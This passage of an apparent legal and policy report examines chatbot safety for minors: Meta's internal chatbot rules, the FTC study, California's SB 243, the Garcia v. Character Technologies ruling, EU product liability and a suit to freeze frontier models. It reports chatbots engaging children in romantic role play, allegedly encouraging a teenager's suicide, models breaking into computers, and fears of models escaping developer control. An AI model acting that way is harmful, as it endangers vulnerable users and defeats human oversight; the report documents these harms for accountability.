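Apple's rule on third-party AI does not apply to models that run on the phone, because no outside company receives the user's data. The supplier may also be unable to monitor requests, as with Samsung's on-device models. Review before listing is more useful for these apps, because the model will behave as it did in testing unless the app later downloads a new one. But someone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight image model without using an app store.

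## Chatbots used by minors and who is liable

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined which behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

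The document allowed a chatbot to tell a child that they were attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Limits this detailed suggest that whoever wrote the passages had thought about what to allow.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said already banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had not enforced its policies consistently. Meta left unchanged other passages that Reuters had questioned. It also declined to release the revised document, so outsiders could not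 check what it now allows chatbots to say to children.

Senator Edward Markey complained to Meta that it had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public. He had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. His second letter cited a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once. Meta and OpenAI introduced new rules for teenagers' chatbot use after the criticism.

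Meta trained the model, wrote the rules and ran the networks where children encountered the chatbots, so there was no outside supplier to blame. The legal obligations of a company in that position are less clear. Section 230, a US statute, protects online services from most liability for what other people post. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, told Horwitz that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it, but that the legal consequences of this difference are not yet settled.

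### The Federal Trade Commission's study

A month after the Reuters report, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots as companions. The FTC (2025) sent the orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All of them had a chatbot with a large public audience. The list included the messaging company Snap but not the AI developer Anthropic.

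The commission asked how each company makes money from users' engagement, develops and approves characters, tests for harm before and after release, enforces its own age limits, and handles personal information from conversations. It used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the answers may never lead to a case.

The commission has not yet published findings from the study. MLex (2026) reported in June that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expected to release a report "sometime next year". That would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said the companies were cooperating and had begun to send data. He wants to understand the market before bringing cases under existing law against deception and unfair practices.

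That law could already apply to some conduct of the kind Reuters described. If a company told parents that its chatbot was suitable for teenagers while its internal rules allowed romantic role play with them, the commission could argue that the company deceived parents, without needing a new legal theory. Waiting for the report also means many states will choose their rules before they see its data.

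The commission confirmed in September 2026 that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Unlike the chatbot study, these inquiries could lead directly to enforcement.

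### California's companion-chatbot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that answer in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 243 places its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, regardless of who trained the model, how much computation the training took or how much revenue the operator has. If a social network licenses a model from a laboratory, gives it a name and a personality, and offers it to Californians, the social network is the operator. The laboratory has no duties under SB 243 for that chatbot, although it would for a companion chatbot it ran itself. A company that buys its model is therefore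 still subject to SB 243, although it can avoid SB 53 this way.

| User | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person | Give a clear notice that it is AI |
| Any user | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service |
| Any user | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
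| A user the operator knows is a minor | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break |
| A user the operator knows is a minor | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct |

California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a chatbot talk to users unless they have a self-harm protocol. The protocol must include crisis referrals, but the law leaves the rest of its contents to the operator and sets no test the chatbot must pass. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many users in danger the system missed. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts,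 which may help, but they do not have to publish an error rate.

SB 243's rules on sexual content cover only explicit images and direct encouragement to engage in explicit conduct. A chatbot that told a 14-year-old it was in love with them would not break those rules as long as it avoided both. Much of what Meta's old standards allowed would therefore still be lawful under this part of the law.

Most protections for children depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so a company that avoids asking has fewer duties than one that checks. Starting in January 2027, California's law on age signals should reduce that advantage for chatbots in apps.

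The statute's definition of a companion is open to argument. It exempts bots used only for customer service, technical help or work, and game characters that talk only about the game. It also exempts a stand-alone smart speaker if its assistant doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or tend to provoke an emotional response. An Echo speaker that only answered questions about the weather would be exempt, but Alexa+ might not be if it remembers a lonely user's troubles and asks about them the next day.

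General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to classify. Few people buy them as companions, but many confide in them, and the definition depends partly on what a system is "capable of". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that decisions about which chatbots a law covers may depend on subjective judgements, such as when repeated interactions amount to a sustained relationship.

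On the more natural reading of the law, Apple is not the operator of every companion app in its store, because the duties refer to the operator's own platform and require control over what the chatbot does. But the literal wording could also cover an app store, since it makes chatbot apps "available" to Californians.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the chatbot law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If 1,000 people each proved injury from one violation, the operator would owe at least $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so breaking the chatbot law may cost a consumer platform more. Claimants will mainly struggle to prove injury, since showing that the operator failed to remind a user to take a break will rarely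 be enough by itself.

### Other state and federal proposals

By June 2026 at least seven states had enacted restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. MLex names California, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Oregon and Washington among them. It reports that Republican and Democratic states were choosing conflicting ways to enforce their rules. More than 35 states had introduced or enacted limits on companion chatbots.

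In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a stricter measure, a bipartisan bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots altogether. Committee members acknowledged that the bill would be hard to pass, and Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, opposes such bans. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills. Ambrose expects a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance without protecting children well. The report recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and opposes age verification and content restrictions carried over from social media.

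SB 243 already looks much like that approach, since it requires notices and a self-harm protocol and has no general age check. The case against an outright ban is stronger for general assistants, which teenagers use for homework, than for products designed to simulate a girlfriend or boyfriend. Parental controls also work less well than they sound. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The sample is tiny, but parents who rely on alerts would want a much better record.

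### The Garcia case

These laws govern how a company runs its chatbot, but they don't settle whether the model's developer must pay damages when a child is harmed. The case that came closest to settling that question was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app let people talk with characters, including fictional ones, and was rated for ages 12 and over. According to his mother's complaint, Sewell became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and from sport, and saw a therapist who did not know he was using it. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

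The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired both men.

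In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated Garcia's allegations as true, as a court must when a defendant asks it to dismiss a case before hearing evidence. She accepted two theories of Google's liability.

Under the first theory, Google had made a component of the app. A component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. She alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led her son to read too much into its words.

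The judge said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used techniques that Google had published. On this reasoning, a laboratory that publishes a research paper is not responsible for everything that others build from it.

Garcia's other theory was that Google had assisted Character Technologies in its wrongdoing, which required actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. The judge found it plausible that Google knew of the danger, because its employees had studied the risks of LaMDA and warned that users might attribute too much meaning to its answers. On the question of substantial help, Google's position resembled Twitter's in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not assisted terrorists who used its network like anyone else. The judge distinguished that case because Google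 had tailored its cloud service to Character Technologies.

Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. Two industry groups supported the request in a brief by NetChoice (2025), which relied on *Taamneh* to dispute that providing cloud services could amount to assistance.

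Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticised the ruling because he feared it could make any company that licensed a model to others strictly liable for whatever they did with it, even if the company had taken care. Model makers might then keep their models for their own products (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The ruling is narrower than that, because the judge made an exception for published techniques and emphasised Google's close involvement. But Goldman's worry has some force, because nearly every chat model has a human-like manner. If that counts as a defect, most suppliers of chat models have sold a defective component.

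The finding on knowledge could also have a perverse effect, because a company that had never studied the risks would have been safer on this point. Google studied them and held the model back, and its caution became evidence that it knew of the danger. Goldman adds that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done since 2021 to deal with the problem.

Two other parts of the ruling apply to any chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Goldman thinks the distinction between design and ideas is illusory, because a court cannot discuss what is wrong with a chatbot without discussing what it tells people.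 The distinction seems workable for a missing age check, but he is probably right about a chatbot that speaks like a lover.

None of these claims went to trial. According to ABC 17 News, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The ruling is one trial judge's view that the claims against Google were plausible, and it does not bind other courts. No court has decided whether Google made a component or knew of a defect.

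MLex had counted at least 20 wrongful-death suits against AI companies by June. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son links to expert help but had also encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app, so the case raises the same questions about defects and speech, but not the question about suppliers.

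### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The supplier's liability now matters much more to anyone with an unsettled claim, because a person injured by a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with its other creditors, and a buyer can often acquire the assets free of old claims.

Brinsa reported an opening bid of $10 million for those assets, which included the app and its users' chat histories. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Google's licence deal two years earlier had been worth over 80 times as much. If the law holds only the operator responsible, a large company can supply the technology for a risky product while a small company with little money carries the liability.

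The sale raised a separate problem because the chats are among the company's most valuable assets. TechSpot reported that the opening bidder's offer depended on receiving them without asking users again, and that 42 state attorneys general moved to block their sale. Character.AI has since said that it will transfer users' data with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

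### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law now covers supplier liability more directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a phone or a remote server. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, and a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude its liability.

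A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for, so a chatbot aimed at teenagers has to be safe for teenagers.

Suppose a laboratory licenses its model to a company that sells a companion app under its own name. A 16-year-old uses the app for months, follows its dieting advice and develops an eating disorder. Treatment costs €40,000, and who owes the money depends on where the defect came from.

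| What went wrong | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous dieting advice, and the app passes it on | The app company as manufacturer and the laboratory as maker of a defective component, each for the full €40,000 |
| The model was sound, but the app company instructed it to encourage extreme dieting | The app company |
| Another firm substantially changed the finished app without the app company's involvement and released its own version | The firm that changed it, unless the defect lies in a part it left alone |
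| Nobody can identify a responsible company based in the EU | The app store, but only under the conditions described below |

In the first row, the teenager can recover the €40,000 from either company, but only once. If the app company pays all of it and a court finds the laboratory three-quarters responsible, the app company could seek €30,000 from the laboratory. If the app company goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did, the teenager can claim the whole sum from the laboratory. A component maker is easier to hold liable under the directive than Google was in Florida, because the teenager doesn't have to prove what the laboratory knew.

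The laboratory has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the app company's instructions. Disputes about this are likely, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on both the model and the instructions, and each company will blame the part the other supplied. The teenager need not wait for the companies to agree on who caused the defect. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if a company fails to comply. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

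Companies that substantially modify a product become liable as manufacturers. Unless product-safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests could well meet this test, even though it would use far less compute than the one-third threshold under the AI Act.

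An online platform is liable only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or a trader under its control, was the supplier. Even then, it is liable only if it fails, within a month of the injured person's request, to name a responsible company in the EU or the business that supplied the product. App stores normally show the developer's name, so they will usually not be liable. A platform that sells a licensed chatbot under its own brand does not have this protection, because it is the manufacturer.

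The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the whole product, and may have to pay any compensation alone. It could be hard to decide whether a large platform's release of open weights is commercial, since free weights may still bring in customers.

A more basic doubt is whether a chatbot's words can make it a defective product. The directive's preamble excludes mere information from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper with wrong health advice was not a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that bad dieting advice is information too. The claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice. That reply seems stronger, because a chatbot, unlike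 a newspaper column, adapts to a vulnerable reader, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules. Judge Conway drew much the same line between design and ideas in Florida.

### The November 2026 suit

Product liability compensates people after an injury. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to prevent future harm by stopping the development of new frontier models. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

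Their claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders against unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices in the complaint:

- using AI systems to improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
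- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger public health or interfere with the use of property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, presumably to show that they were harmed themselves and so have a right to sue. Much of their evidence is warnings from the companies' executives, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

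The claim about hacking looks the most promising, since breaking into computers is already illegal and several of these companies have admitted that their models did it. The claim about superintelligence is much harder to win, because no statute forbids developing it and the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that the nuisance law does. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry while Congress and the California legislature are debating how to regulate it. No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November.

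The theory applies to companies as developers, so Google and Meta are defendants because of the models they train. Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants, but an order against the developers would affect them. Some of their assistants run on models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the order would stop the supply of new models.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.
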